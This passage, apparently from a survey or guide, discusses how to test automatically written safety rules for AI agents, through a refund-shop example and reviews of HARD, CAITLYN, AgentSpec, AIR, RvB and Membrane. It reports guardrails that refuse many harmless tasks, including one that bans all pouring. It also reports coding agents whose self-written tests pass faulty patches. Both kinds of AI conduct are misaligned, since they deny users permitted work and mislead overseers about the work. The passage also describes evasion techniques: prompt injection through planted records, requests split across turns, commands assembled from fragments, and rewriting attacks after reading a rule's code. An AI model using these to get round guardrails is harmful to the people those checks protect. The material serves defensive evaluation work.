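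In two cases from the paper, the gate rules and the rewritten instructions each caught an attack that the other missed. In the first, a user asked for a list of programs that run with administrator rights and called it a security audit. A gate rule recognised the command and blocked it. The rewritten instructions made an exception for authorised audits, and the agent accepted the user's word that this was one. In the second, a user asked for a software package that secretly stole passwords. The instructions led the agent to refuse. The gate rule looked for two suspicious terms on the same line, but they were on different lines, so it missed the attack.

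The first case also applies to the shop, which should look up a supervisor's approval in its own records, just as it should rely on the bank's record of a returned payment.

### When attackers adapt

The researchers also tested HARD against two kinds of adaptive attack. In one, the attacker rewrote a harmful request after seeing how the agent had responded. HARD let 26.5% of these attacks through, compared with 30.1% for the best handcrafted defence and 36.1% for no defence. Across the 83 test tasks, HARD let through only three fewer attacks than the best handcrafted defence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

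In the other kind, the attacker spread a harmful goal over several requests that each looked innocent, much like the shop's three refunds. Here the version of HARD that rewrote only the instructions did best:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Best handcrafted defence | 24.1% |
| HARD, gate only | 26.5% |
| HARD, both components | 12.1% |
| HARD, instructions only | 4.8% |

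Over five rounds, the gate-only version accumulated 97 rules. Attack success fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the tasks HARD used to write the rules, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on the held-out tasks, so the gate rules had largely overfitted. In one case, the attacker assembled a forbidden command from fragments over several messages, and none of the 18 gate rules then in force detected the assembled command.

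Adding a gate to the instructions made the results worse, and the reason is less obvious. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the router sent many failures to the gate, which left fewer for improving the instructions. This is plausible, and the instructions in the combined version lacked a rule against disguised commands. If the explanation is right, a system should probably send each failure to both components, even when a pattern seems able to handle it.

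### CAITLYN: hiding the attack from the rule writer

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the acceptance test that HARD lacks. It is designed to scan the text that an agent reads from outside sources and block any that contains an attack. It starts with a library of 24 defences, some of them scripts and others prompts for a language model. When an attack gets past these defences, CAITLYN tries to write a new one.

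A language model, the generator, proposes up to three candidates per round. A second model, the reviewer, criticises them. A program called the verifier then runs each candidate on samples of text. The lesson store records what worked and what failed, and passes up to ten relevant lessons to the generator in the next round. If no candidate has succeeded, CAITLYN stops after five rounds or 40,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

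The verifier accepts a candidate rule *r* only if

r(x) = 1 for every x in T, and Σ r(b) ≤ 1 over the five samples b in B

where *r* is 1 if the rule fires and 0 if it doesn't, *T* contains the attacks that prompted the rule, and *B* contains five harmless texts. In words, the rule must catch every one of those attacks and may block at most one harmless text.

Five harmless texts are very few. If a rule blocks a fifth of all harmless texts, the chance that it blocks no more than one of five random ones is

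0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.74

Such a rule would therefore pass about three times in four. CAITLYN then applies a second filter to remove rules that are too broad. In the main experiment, 18 of 77 attempts produced a total of 24 accepted rules, and the second filter removed 20 of them.

The generator never sees the text of the new attack. It receives a profile with the text's length, the number of samples, any matches with known keywords, signs of encoding, and the entropy (how random the characters look). If it saw the text, it could write a rule that passes the verifier just by copying part of the attack. Suppose someone plants a message in the shop's inbox saying that order 4417 is exempt from the refund limit. A generator that saw the message could propose blocking any text that contains "4417". This rule would catch the attack and probably allow all five harmless texts, but the attacker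 could evade it by choosing another order.

The generator does see the text of some earlier attacks, which may seem to defeat the purpose. CAITLYN picks the ones that share the most words with the new attack, using the measure

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words or word parts that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. The earlier attacks serve only as background, and a rule does not have to catch them to pass, so the generator can't read the verifier's exact test strings from them. If the new attack is almost a copy of an old one, the old text does reveal most of its wording, but this is less of a problem because a rule that uses the shared wording covers at least two attacks.

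The barrier did not prevent overfitting, though. Each of the four rules that survived the main experiment looks for a single line of text within a narrow range of lengths, with high entropy and a particular way of passing text to the command line. The attacks that prompted the rules had these same properties. The generator could not copy the attacks' wording, so it copied their measurable properties instead. An attacker might evade such a rule by adding a sentence.

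### CAITLYN's results on new attacks

To test the system, Liang and colleagues built a benchmark called Emerging, with 200 attacks in nine families. The attacks look like ordinary content, such as a contact record with a false address in its status field. Half were available for writing rules, and the other half were held out.

With the starting library, between 77.0% and 79.5% of the attacks succeeded against three agents, about the same as with no defence. With the four new rules, the rate fell to between 38.5% and 39.5%. These figures cover all 200 attacks, including those that CAITLYN had used to write the rules. The results by family are more informative:

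| Families | Attacks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status Field, Policy Delta, Search Mirror | 75 | 96–100% | 0–4% |
| Freshness Framing, Latest Event, Directory Alias, Ledger Update | 85 | 83–100% | 83–100% |
| Mail Followup, Operational Command | 40 | 0% | 0% |

The rules stopped nearly all attacks in the first three families, including the held-out attacks, but had almost no effect on the next four. Attacks from the last two families never succeeded, even against agents with no defence. CAITLYN can therefore extend a rule to new attacks in a family it has covered, but its rules barely helped with other families.

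In a second experiment, the researchers introduced the families one at a time and measured only whether CAITLYN detected the 100 held-out attacks. Detection rose from 16% to 30%, while false positives stayed at 1.6%. All 14 additional detections came from two small families, four from Ledger Update and ten from Mail Followup. The Mail Followup attacks had never succeeded against any agent, so only the four Ledger Update detections would have made a practical difference.

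When CAITLYN received the failures from all nine families at once, it found no acceptable rule, because no single candidate could catch such different attacks. The shop's leaked address needed its own rule for the same reason.

The starting library also blocked harmless conversations. On ASPI, a benchmark in which the attack arrives in a reply to the agent's question, it blocked between 12.9% and 19.4% of them, depending on the agent, while the other defences blocked at most 9.7%. The researchers say this happened because the harmless conversations resembled attacks. These figures don't measure the rules that CAITLYN writes, but new rules can only add to the library's false positives.

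Finally, the researchers gave an attacker the source code of the four new rules and up to five attempts to rewrite each blocked attack. The attacker could not rewrite 50 of the 113 blocked attacks, because the rules matched something the attacker needed to keep. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 through. CAITLYN then wrote one more rule that caught all 38, and false positives rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. The researchers did not let the attacker try again, so it is unknown how long the new rule would have kept working.

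## Testing whether a rule works beyond the known scenarios

A new rule nearly always stops the failures that prompted it, because its author keeps revising it until it does. Stopping those failures is therefore weak evidence that the rule will stop the next customer who tries something similar. To test whether the rule has overfitted, the shop needs scenarios that didn't influence it, and these are harder to find than they might seem.

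### Where overfitting comes from

When a rule fails on new scenarios, the easiest cause to spot is wording copied from the known ones, as in the shop's draft rule about a customer who demands $500 and refuses to wait. Hiding the text from the rule generator helps only partly, because the generator can still fit rules to other features. CAITLYN's generator was not given the text of the new attacks, but it still fitted its rules to their length and randomness.

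When developers divide their scenarios into one set for writing a rule and another for testing it, near-duplicates across the two sets make the test less reliable. Testing software often produces many versions of one failure, each with a different name, product or amount. If some versions end up in each set, the rule's author has already seen near-copies of the test scenarios.

Overfitting can also come from choosing among many candidates. If a program drafts dozens of rules and keeps the one with the highest test score, the selection favours rules that scored well by chance as well as rules that are good. This happens even if neither the program nor its developers read the test scenarios, because the scores alone guide the choice.

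### Forty failures, split two ways

Suppose the shop has 40 failed tests in four families of ten. In each test, the agent refunds more than $200 on one order without approval.

| Family | How the agent overpays | A clause that stops it: "Block a refund that takes the order above $200 if..." |
|---|---|---|
| Split payments | Several payments to one card in one conversation | "...an earlier payment in this conversation went to the same card" |
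| Return visits | One payment on each of several days | "...the order had a refund on an earlier day" |
| Store credit | A card payment plus store credit | "...part of the refund is store credit" |
| Second card | Payments to two cards in one conversation | "...the payments go to different cards" |

Two people each draft a rule from 30 of the failures, and the shop tests both rules on the remaining ten. The first person writes a clause for each family of failures among the 30. The second writes a general rule that everything refunded on one order counts towards the $200 limit.

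If the shop picks the ten test cases at random, the remaining 30 almost certainly include all four families. They miss one only if the ten form a complete family, which has a chance of about 1 in 212 million. The rule with separate clauses therefore has a clause for each family. If the shop instead holds out a whole family, this rule has only three clauses, and none of them fits the test cases.

| Ten test cases | One clause per family seen | General rule |
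|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | catches 10 of 10 | catches 10 of 10 |
| A whole family | catches 0 of 10 | catches 10 of 10 |

Testing on a random split cannot distinguish these two rules. But the difference matters when a customer finds a fifth way to get the money, such as a discount on the next order.

The shop can hold out each family in turn and have the rule redrafted from the other three. This is a good test of the drafting method, but the final rule, written from all four families, still needs a test on something new.

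Failures should also be grouped into families by cause, and scenarios generated from the same template or the same real incident should stay together. If the shop grouped its failures by product, every group would probably contain all four kinds of overpayment, and holding out a group would be no harder a test than a random split. Without this precaution, a small drop on held-out cases is weak evidence that a rule works beyond the known scenarios. AutoSpec's transfer test had this weakness because its random split left similar traces on both sides.

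### How much a small test can show

Suppose the general rule catches all the unsafe cases in a new test of 30. If the rule misses a share *p* of such cases, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For *n* = 30, the bound is 9.5%, which means a rule that let through almost one in ten unsafe cases would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score.

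The formula assumes that the scenarios are independent. If the 30 scenarios are ten versions each of three cases, and the rule gives the same result on every version of a case, then *n* is 3 and the bound rises to 63%.

| Independent scenarios, none missed | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Adding reworded copies of the same scenarios to a test barely strengthens the evidence. The bounds on the miss rate apply only to cases like those in the test, so an attacker who looks for the rule's weak spot can succeed far more often than the miss rate suggests.

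Choosing among candidates needs a different calculation. Suppose 20 candidate rules each truly catch 70% of unsafe cases, and the shop tries each one on 20 scenarios. Any single candidate has a 3.5% chance of catching 18 or more. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.035)²⁰ ≈ 0.51

With 100 candidates, the chance that at least one scores 90% by luck is 97%, so the shop could easily choose a rule that catches only 70% of unsafe cases. Real candidates are often variations on one draft and fail on the same cases, which makes a lucky score less likely. Either way, the remedy is to test the winner on a second set of scenarios that played no part in the choice, where a 70% rule would catch about 14 of 20.

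*When Rules Learn* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to a task unrelated to safety. An agent wrote rules for rewording queries so that a search engine would find the relevant Chinese court cases. It spent up to 500 steps creating rules, trying combinations and dropping poor rules, using 100 development queries. The researchers then tested the best-scoring combination on 700 other queries. With the strongest of four models as the agent, the average share of relevant cases found was 61.6%, compared with 60.5% for three rules written by people and 58.7% with no rules. With the smallest model, it was 60.3%, slightly below the human-written rules. These gains are modest, but searching through hundreds of combinations cannot have inflated them, because the search did not use the 700 test queries.

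### AgentSpec: new cases of familiar dangers

Safety researchers have not always separated the scenarios used to write rules from those used to test them, but Wang and colleagues did when they had o1 write rules in AgentSpec. They gave the model a description of each agent and its tools, three rules written by human developers, and a tenth of the risky scenarios as examples. They then tested the rules on the other nine-tenths. Because the driving dataset was so small, they showed o1 only the traffic laws and no examples from the dataset. The counts in the table are inferred from the percentages reported in the paper.

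| Agent | Examples shown | Rules | Held-out scenarios stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 75 of 750 | 25 | 589 of 675 (87.26%) |
| Household robot | 25 of 250 | 10 | 215 of 225 (95.56%) |
| Self-driving car | none | 6 | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |

The code scenarios come from 25 risk categories with 30 prompts each, and o1 received a description of each risk. If the researchers spread the 75 examples evenly, o1 also received three prompts from every category. The test therefore used new cases from known families, as the shop's random split did.

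Even so, some of the rules overfitted. Wang and colleagues found that o1 tended to generalise only within the scope of its examples. For instance, a rule to protect critical configuration files might cover only the files and folders named in the examples and miss similar ones.

The rules missed 86 code scenarios, and it would help to know how the misses were distributed across categories. Categories had an average of 27 held-out prompts, so three useless rules could account for 81 of the misses, or every rule might have missed three or four prompts. The overall score would be the same, but in the first case three dangers would have no protection. A test should therefore report its results by category.

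In the paper's robot results, the labels for precision (95.56%) and recall (70.96%) are probably swapped. The paper's table gives 95.56% as the share of risky scenarios stopped, which is recall. If the rules also blocked 88 safe tasks, then 215 of the 303 blocked tasks were unsafe, a precision of 70.96%. The researchers also say they used safe tasks to calculate recall, although only precision depends on safe tasks. If the labels are swapped, the rules missed fewer than one in twenty dangerous cases, but nearly three in ten of the tasks they blocked were harmless.

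In one of the paper's examples, o1 was asked to prevent unsafe pouring and banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a houseplant. Another rule was too narrow and let the robot heat a kettle filled with wine.

The driving rules show that a rule can be too narrow even when its author has no examples to copy. One law limits speed in fog and rain, but o1's rule applied the limit only in the fast lane. Eight scenarios are also very few, so with five successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 91%.

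Wang and colleagues also measured how general their handwritten rules were by dividing the number of scenarios by the number of rules. For code, this gives 750/25, or 30 scenarios per rule, but that figure mostly reflects the dataset, which has 25 categories of 30 prompts. One handwritten rule about pouring stopped 96 of the robot scenarios. This result is more informative, although the researchers knew the dataset's risks when they wrote the rule.

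### AIR: examples that may also be test cases

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that responds to harm after it has happened. Each incident rule names, in plain language, the tool that triggers a check, the harm to look for and the repair. For example, if an agent copies a password file into an unprotected folder, the rule has it delete the copy and make sure no other sensitive files remain there. The agent then abandons the task and writes a guardrail rule that blocks similar plans in future.

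In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote the incident rules. Its prompt contained three rules written by human developers and some risky tasks from the test datasets. The paper doesn't mention a held-out set or any unused parts of the datasets. The test totals of 750, 250 and 210 tasks match the full sets from the main experiment (25 categories of 30 tasks, 10 of 25 and 7 of 30). Unless the example tasks came from unused parts of the datasets, they were also test cases.

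The detection rate covers only tasks in which the agent caused an incident. For the worst case, the last column of the table assumes that every example led to an incident that the rules detected, and removes all the examples.

| Agent | Examples in the prompt | Incidents detected | Without the examples, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 25 | 471 of 557 (84.6%) | 446 of 532 (83.8%) |
| Household robot | 20 | 143 of 149 (96.0%) | 123 of 129 (95.3%) |
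| Web browser | 25 | 39 of 44 (88.6%) | 14 of 19 (73.7%) |

Overlap would hardly change the results for code and robots, but it could explain much of the browser result. Near-duplicates are a bigger concern for code. Xiao and colleagues observe that the tasks within a category are so alike that one rule often covers them all, while a different kind of risk usually needs another rule. GPT-5 had as many examples as there were categories, so it may well have seen one from each.

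Xiao and colleagues describe GPT-5 rules that are either too narrow or too broad. One condition, "put metal fork in microwave", misses every other dangerous object. Another, that a microwave may cause a fire hazard, is so abstract that it raises false alarms on ordinary cooking. They conclude that people need to check and correct such rules.

The guardrail rules are closer to the shop's situation because AIR writes them from failures. To test these rules, the researchers sampled tasks and ran them in three rounds. The first round had no guardrail rules. After each incident in the first two rounds, AIR could add a rule or refine an existing one.

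| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The paper's claim that these rules generalise beyond individual tasks is partly supported. Nine rules eventually prevented all 54 of the code agent's incidents, so most of them must have covered several tasks. But every round used the same tasks, and the rules came from incidents in those tasks. The tasks were also all risky, so a rule that blocked everything would have cut incidents to zero immediately. A fresh sample of risky and safe tasks in the third round would have been a much better test.

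### RvB: three tests of one guardrail

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail in three ways, one of which was rerunning old failures. In their system, one set of models attacks a chatbot and another writes rules to protect it. The attacker starts from harmful requests in HarmBench and has up to 30 attempts to get each one past the current guardrail. The defender reads the successful attacks, adds more general rules and tries the new guardrail on harmless requests. The attacker then starts again.

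The most demanding test used attacks written against the current guardrail. Over four rounds, the share of harmful requests that the guardrail stopped rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of attempts a successful attack took rose from 1.5 to about 11. This is progress against attacks the defender had not seen, but the attacker still succeeded with 55% of the requests and would probably have succeeded with more if allowed more than 30 attempts. The underlying requests also seem to have stayed the same, so the attacks were new only in wording and strategy.

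Huang and colleagues also tested later guardrails against attacks from earlier rounds, calculating the share of attack set *j* that guardrail *i* blocks for every *j* ≤ *i*. Newer guardrails blocked more of the old attacks, which the researchers cite as evidence that the defender learned generalisable rules. However, the defender had written guardrail *i* from the attacks of rounds 1 to *i*, so it had already seen every attack in the test. The results do show that later rules did not undo earlier ones, which is worth checking whenever software edits a policy, but they don't show that the rules generalise.

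The last test used 100 randomly selected prompts from four outside benchmarks. The starting guardrail left almost no room for improvement. The share of prompts blocked rose from 96% to 99% on JailbreakBench and reached 100% on AdvBench. The researchers probably drew 100 prompts from each benchmark, because a score of 99% would be impossible if the 100 were split evenly into 25 each. In that case, the gain on JailbreakBench is three prompts, which could easily be chance.

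That starting guardrail blocked 96% of the JailbreakBench prompts but stopped none of the harmful requests once the attacker could tailor its attacks. So a high score on a fixed public benchmark is weak evidence that a guardrail will withstand someone trying to get past it.

### The same problem in program repair

Software engineers faced this problem in automated program repair years before anyone generated safety rules. Repair tools typically take a faulty program and a set of tests, and try changes to the code until all the tests pass. The patch corresponds to the candidate rule, and the tests correspond to the known scenarios.

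*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured how well such patches generalise. The researchers collected 998 faulty student versions of six small programs from a beginners' course. For each program, the instructor had written one set of tests from the assignment's requirements. Software had generated a second, independent set, with a few manual additions, to exercise every branch of a correct solution. Two repair tools generated patches using the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran those patches on the second set.

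Every patch passed all the tests that the tool had used. On the other set, the median patch from each tool passed only 75%. Several of the detailed findings bear on safety rules:

- **Good programs had more to lose.** When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. A policy that mostly works may be similarly vulnerable to a careless amendment.
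- **Shorter patches did not overfit less.** Several rule-writing systems prefer the simplest rule that fits, which is sensible but is no substitute for new tests.
- **Broader tests produced better patches.** Patches also generalised better when the tools worked from the instructor's tests than when they worked from the generated ones. It probably pays to write scenarios from a statement of the harm, as well as having software produce variations.
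- **People overfitted too.** The tools did no worse than the students who repaired their own programs, so the shop should test a handwritten rule just as strictly.

Deriving a patch by logic does not prevent overfitting. In 2018, Le, Thung and colleagues found it in tools that work out the conditions a correct patch must satisfy, much as AutoSpec does for rules. Generating more tests may not help much either. In an experiment with 224 bugs, *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) found that extra tests often changed the patch but rarely turned a wrong one into a correct one.

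*Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research on several repair methods which concluded that overfitting may be less of a problem than people had assumed. But when *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classified the errors in patches written by language models, 16.38% were overfitting patches, which pass the developers' tests but are still wrong.

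Coding agents add another difficulty because they often write their own tests. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) counted how often a patch passed the agent's test but failed the project's real ones. The rate was 17–26% for SWE-agent, which decides its own steps, and 4–5% for Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence. The models behind them, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, so current rates may differ. In the shop example, a model that misreads the refund limit as applying to each payment could write both a faulty rule and tests that the rule passes.

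Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, reviewed 33 studies and benchmarks and concluded that "independent" is too vague a label for a test. Developers may withhold a test until they have chosen a patch, so that it doesn't influence their choice. But if the same model wrote the test and the patch, both can contain the same misunderstanding. The withheld test may also have been in the model's training data. The models in the rule-writing experiments may likewise have seen RedCode and HarmBench in training, since both are public.

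Wu and colleagues also describe experiments by Long and Rinard in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When Long and Rinard gave the tools more patches to choose from, those that accepted an early passing patch found fewer correct repairs. A larger pool of candidate rules could likewise make the shop's choice worse if its tests are weak.

Huang and colleagues found an extreme form of overfitting when they used RvB to repair ten security holes in a pharmacy website. When a comparison defender worked without the attacker's reports, up to 60% of its changes stopped the attack only because they broke the service. The researchers caught this by also checking that the site still worked. The defender that received the attacker's detailed reports broke nothing.

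### A test procedure for the shop

The shop could test its refund rule as follows:

1. **Hold out whole families.** Before anyone drafts a rule, the shop groups its failures by cause and sets at least one family aside. The author sees neither these scenarios nor any scores on them.
2. **Choose the rule on one set and test it on another.** The author can revise freely on the remaining failures and compare candidates on a separate selection set. The shop records how many candidates took part, then runs only the winner on the held-out family.
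3. **Write fresh scenarios after fixing the rule.** Someone who has not read the rule works from the description of the harm, "more than $200 on one order without approval". If a model helps, it should be a different one from the model that wrote the rule. The new set should include harmless refunds that look suspicious.
4. **Let testers adapt.** Other testers read the rule and try to get round it. They might ask the agent to cancel an order and enter it again under a new number, so that the total starts from zero. The shop sets the number of attempts in advance and reports it with the result.
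5. **Count independent cases.** Ten versions of one trick count as one case. The shop reports results for each family, along with the miss rate that a test of this size cannot rule out.
6. **Retire used tests.** Once a failure has led to a change in the rule, that scenario can no longer show how the rule handles new cases. The shop keeps it to check that later amendments do not bring the old failure back, and writes new scenarios to test the amended rule.

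## Measuring what a rule does to legitimate use and to other rules

A customer returns a coat, a pair of boots and a lamp that she ordered together for $500, so the shop owes her $500. The general rule applies the $200 limit to the total refunded on an order, so the agent can refund $200 for the coat but has to wait for a supervisor to refund the rest. The failed tests could not have revealed this problem, because in every one of them the shop paid out money it did not owe.

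The labels also hid this problem, because the shop has been calling a case unsafe whenever the refunds on an order pass $200 without approval, and by that definition the rule correctly stops her. The shop has to decide whether it wants supervisors to check ordinary returns. If it doesn't, the harm to prevent is paying out more than $200 without getting the goods back, and the rule needs an exception for items the warehouse has recorded as received.

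### Why rules written from failures block too much

When the test cases are all failures, a broader rule can only score the same or better. Each new failure is a reason to widen the rule, and no test case gives a reason to narrow it.

*Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this drift in guardrails that keep notes on past attacks and look up similar notes when a new request arrives. As the notes accumulate, more harmless requests resemble one of them. The researchers tested several guardrails on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each harmful task for tool-using agents with a harmless counterpart. Earlier guardrails with this kind of memory refused 28–53% of the harmless tasks, while guardrails with fixed safety training refused 73–85%.

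Their own system, Membrane, refused 7–14%. Each of its notes specifies when to block a request and which similar requests to allow. A note about persuasive requests for weapons, for example, allows brainstorming about safety protocols. Membrane learns from pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, and can revise its notes if it allows the harmful request or refuses the harmless one.

HarmBench has no harmless counterparts, so the researchers had to write their own to make those pairs. Membrane also learned from the same kind of pairs it was tested on, which probably helped it.

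Choi and colleagues score guardrails with a different F1 from the one that MAC and AutoSpec use:

F1 = 2(1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / ((1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR))

ASR is the share of harmful requests that succeed, and FRR is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail refuses. The choice of score can change which rule is chosen. In the earlier example of eight refund conversations, a draft rule did better than the old rules on MAC's score even though it blocked half of the safe conversations. On the score based on ASR and FRR, the draft and the old rules both get 0.67, so a system that accepts only improvements would reject the draft.

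### Building matched benign cases

A matched benign case has the topic and form of an attack but not the harm. The simplest way to write one is to take a failed test and change only the fact that made it harmful.

| Failed test | Matched benign case | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| $200, $200 and $100 on one order, nothing sent back | The same payments for three items that the warehouse has received | The goods came back |
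| $150 on Monday and $150 on Tuesday | The bank returned Monday's payment, so the agent sends it again | The customer received only one payment |
| $200 to a card and $100 in store credit | The same, after a supervisor approved $300 | Approval |
| The agent reads out another customer's address | The agent reads a verified customer her own address | Whose address it is |

The first row shows the fault in the general rule. The other rows test whether that rule's exceptions work and whether a new rule about addresses is too broad.

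Language models can write such pairs in bulk. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the generator writes two prompts on one topic. One asks for facts, history or an explanation, and the other asks for something like propaganda or incitement. The instructions call for 40% clear cases, 40% borderline cases and 20% mixed cases. Borderline cases are useful because they show where a rule's boundary lies, but people should check the labels on these cases.

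Benign test cases can easily be too obviously harmless. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes 200 generated pairs in which both prompts are 12–14 words long, share the main topic words and open with a direct command. The harmless prompts avoid phrases such as "explain security measures to prevent", because models classify these as safe and almost never refuse prompts containing them. With more ambiguous wording, models refused about 18–20% of the harmless prompts. At the shop, a test customer who opens with "I have returned everything and have the receipts" would be too easy in the same way, because real customers write "where's my money".

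The designers chose prompts that were hard to judge, so the 18–20% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users are refused. The same is true of refusal rates on XSTest, a common test set whose 250 safe prompts resemble unsafe requests. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes experiments that used 100 harmless prompts from real conversations while searching for a way to make a model refuse, and XSTest to evaluate the result. The shop likewise needs matched cases to find out what kind of mistakes a rule makes, and a random sample of real refunds to find out how often it makes them.

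### What small error rates do to a million requests

Suppose a much larger service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A new rule catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the legitimate requests.

| Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 legitimate requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

The rule's precision is 90/5,090, or 1.8%. In general, precision depends on the recall *r*, the false-positive rate *f* and the share of requests that are attacks, *π*:

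precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

On a test set with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 legitimate requests, the same rule would block 900 attacks and five legitimate requests, for a precision of 99.4%. Only the mix of cases has changed. In real use, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 legitimate requests, for half the blocked requests to be attacks.

Few services publish what share of their inputs are attacks. Liang and colleagues state in *CAITLYN* that the vast majority of real inputs are benign, but give no figure.

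Whether 5,000 wrong blocks a day are acceptable depends on what the rule does with a blocked request. If it asks the user to confirm, most people lose a few seconds. If it sends each one to a person for a minute's review, the service needs almost 85 hours of review a day, or about eleven people on eight-hour shifts. Only one in every 57 requests they review will be an attack, and reviewers who see so few attacks may well start approving everything.

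A small test on harmless cases cannot detect error rates like these. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) reports rules for network attacks that detected 81.5% of 281 known vulnerabilities and raised no false alarms on 281 harmless communications. By the calculation in the previous section, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.1% after a perfect result on 281 independent cases. At a million requests a day, that rate would wrongly block over 10,000 requests daily. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes about 600 harmless cases with no errors.

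Ordinary cases are easy to collect. The service can replay a day's log through the rule and count the requests it blocks. When only one request in 10,000 is an attack, nearly everything blocked is a false positive, so the count is a good estimate of the number of false positives even before anyone labels the requests.

### How errors add up across rules

A rule that wrongly blocks 0.2% of legitimate requests might pass review without comment. If a policy has 25 such rules and their errors are independent, the share of legitimate requests that at least one of them blocks is

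1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁵ ≈ 4.9%

That is about 49,000 requests a day. The total would be 0.2% if all 25 rules made their mistakes on the same requests, and 5% if no two did. Real policies fall somewhere between, and finding the total requires testing the whole policy.

Wrong blocks also accumulate over the many actions an agent can take in one task. If a guardrail has a 0.5% chance of wrongly blocking each harmless action, independently of the others, then a harmless task with 20 actions has a 9.5% chance of being blocked at least once.

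A sensible reviewer would look at what a new rule adds to the existing policy. Suppose a draft rule catches 30 unsafe cases and blocks 40 of 10,000 ordinary requests. If the existing rules already stop 28 of those unsafe cases but only five of those ordinary requests, the draft catches two more unsafe cases and blocks 35 more ordinary requests. When rules overlap like this, testing the draft alone usually makes it look much better than it is.

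Contradictions between rules are worse for the customer. If the guardrail blocks whenever any rule is triggered, the $200 limit always overrides the promise of a full refund on the faulty kettle, even though no one at the shop decided that it should.

Exceptions can also cancel each other. Say the shop adopts the exception for returned goods, and a tester then gets a refund by posting an empty box. The shop adds that an item over $100 counts towards the limit until the warehouse has opened the parcel. In January, parcels pile up and customers complain, so the shop adds that a parcel unopened after two days is treated as opened. In the next busy week, an empty box sits unopened for two days and the agent issues the refund. Each amendment solved a real problem and would pass a test on the case that prompted it.

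Twenty-five rules make 300 pairs. The empty box case needed three rules, and there are 2,300 combinations of three, more than anyone will read through. The shop can at least rerun its old failures and benign cases on the complete policy after every amendment, and write new cases in which several exceptions apply at once.

### SafePyramid: can a model apply rules that interact?

In code, a program settles such interactions the same way every time. A guardrail that is a language model has to work them out afresh for each conversation. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested how well models do this. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, in ten areas such as privacy and fraud, and each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty:

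- **L0** has about 16 separate rules. Some apply to the conversation, and others only share its topic.
- **L1** adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules. In one example, a user's deadline waives a rule about legal disclaimers, but the chatbot must instead tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers have cleared it.
- **L2** has about 33 rules written in invented terms, so that a model cannot fall back on familiar ideas of safety.

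The model must list every rule the chatbot broke, typically about six. The table shows how often the ten frontier models got the list exactly right.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4% | 29.6% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.8% | 30.1% | 10.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 45.4% | 30.6% | 12.4% |
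| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Hunyuan-HY3-Preview | 39.2% | 31.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-Max-Preview | 51.9% | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.7% | 20.3% | 6.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |

The paper calls GPT-5.5 the best model because it leads on a score that gives partial credit, but Claude Opus 4.7 had more exact matches on L0 and L2. The scores exclude cases that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% for GPT-5.5 and 5.1% for Claude.

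These figures look worse than they are. If errors on separate rules were independent, GPT-5.5 would need to judge about 96% of individual rules correctly to get 54.0% of the L0 lists right. The same accuracy would also produce its L1 result, so much of the drop between the two levels could come from having more rules to judge. For L2, the required accuracy falls to about 94%. A guardrail that finds five of six broken rules would still block the conversation. SafePyramid is the wrong test for a shop that wants to know how many harmless conversations a guardrail would flag, because the test's conversations break so many rules.

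The kinds of error are more useful to someone drafting rules. On L0, models often matched a word in the conversation without checking who had said it or whether the chatbot had rejected the idea. On L1, exceptions caused the most errors for most models. Models often applied an exception because of one phrase when the rest of the conversation ruled it out. In the shop example, a model might treat "I'll send it back" as a return.

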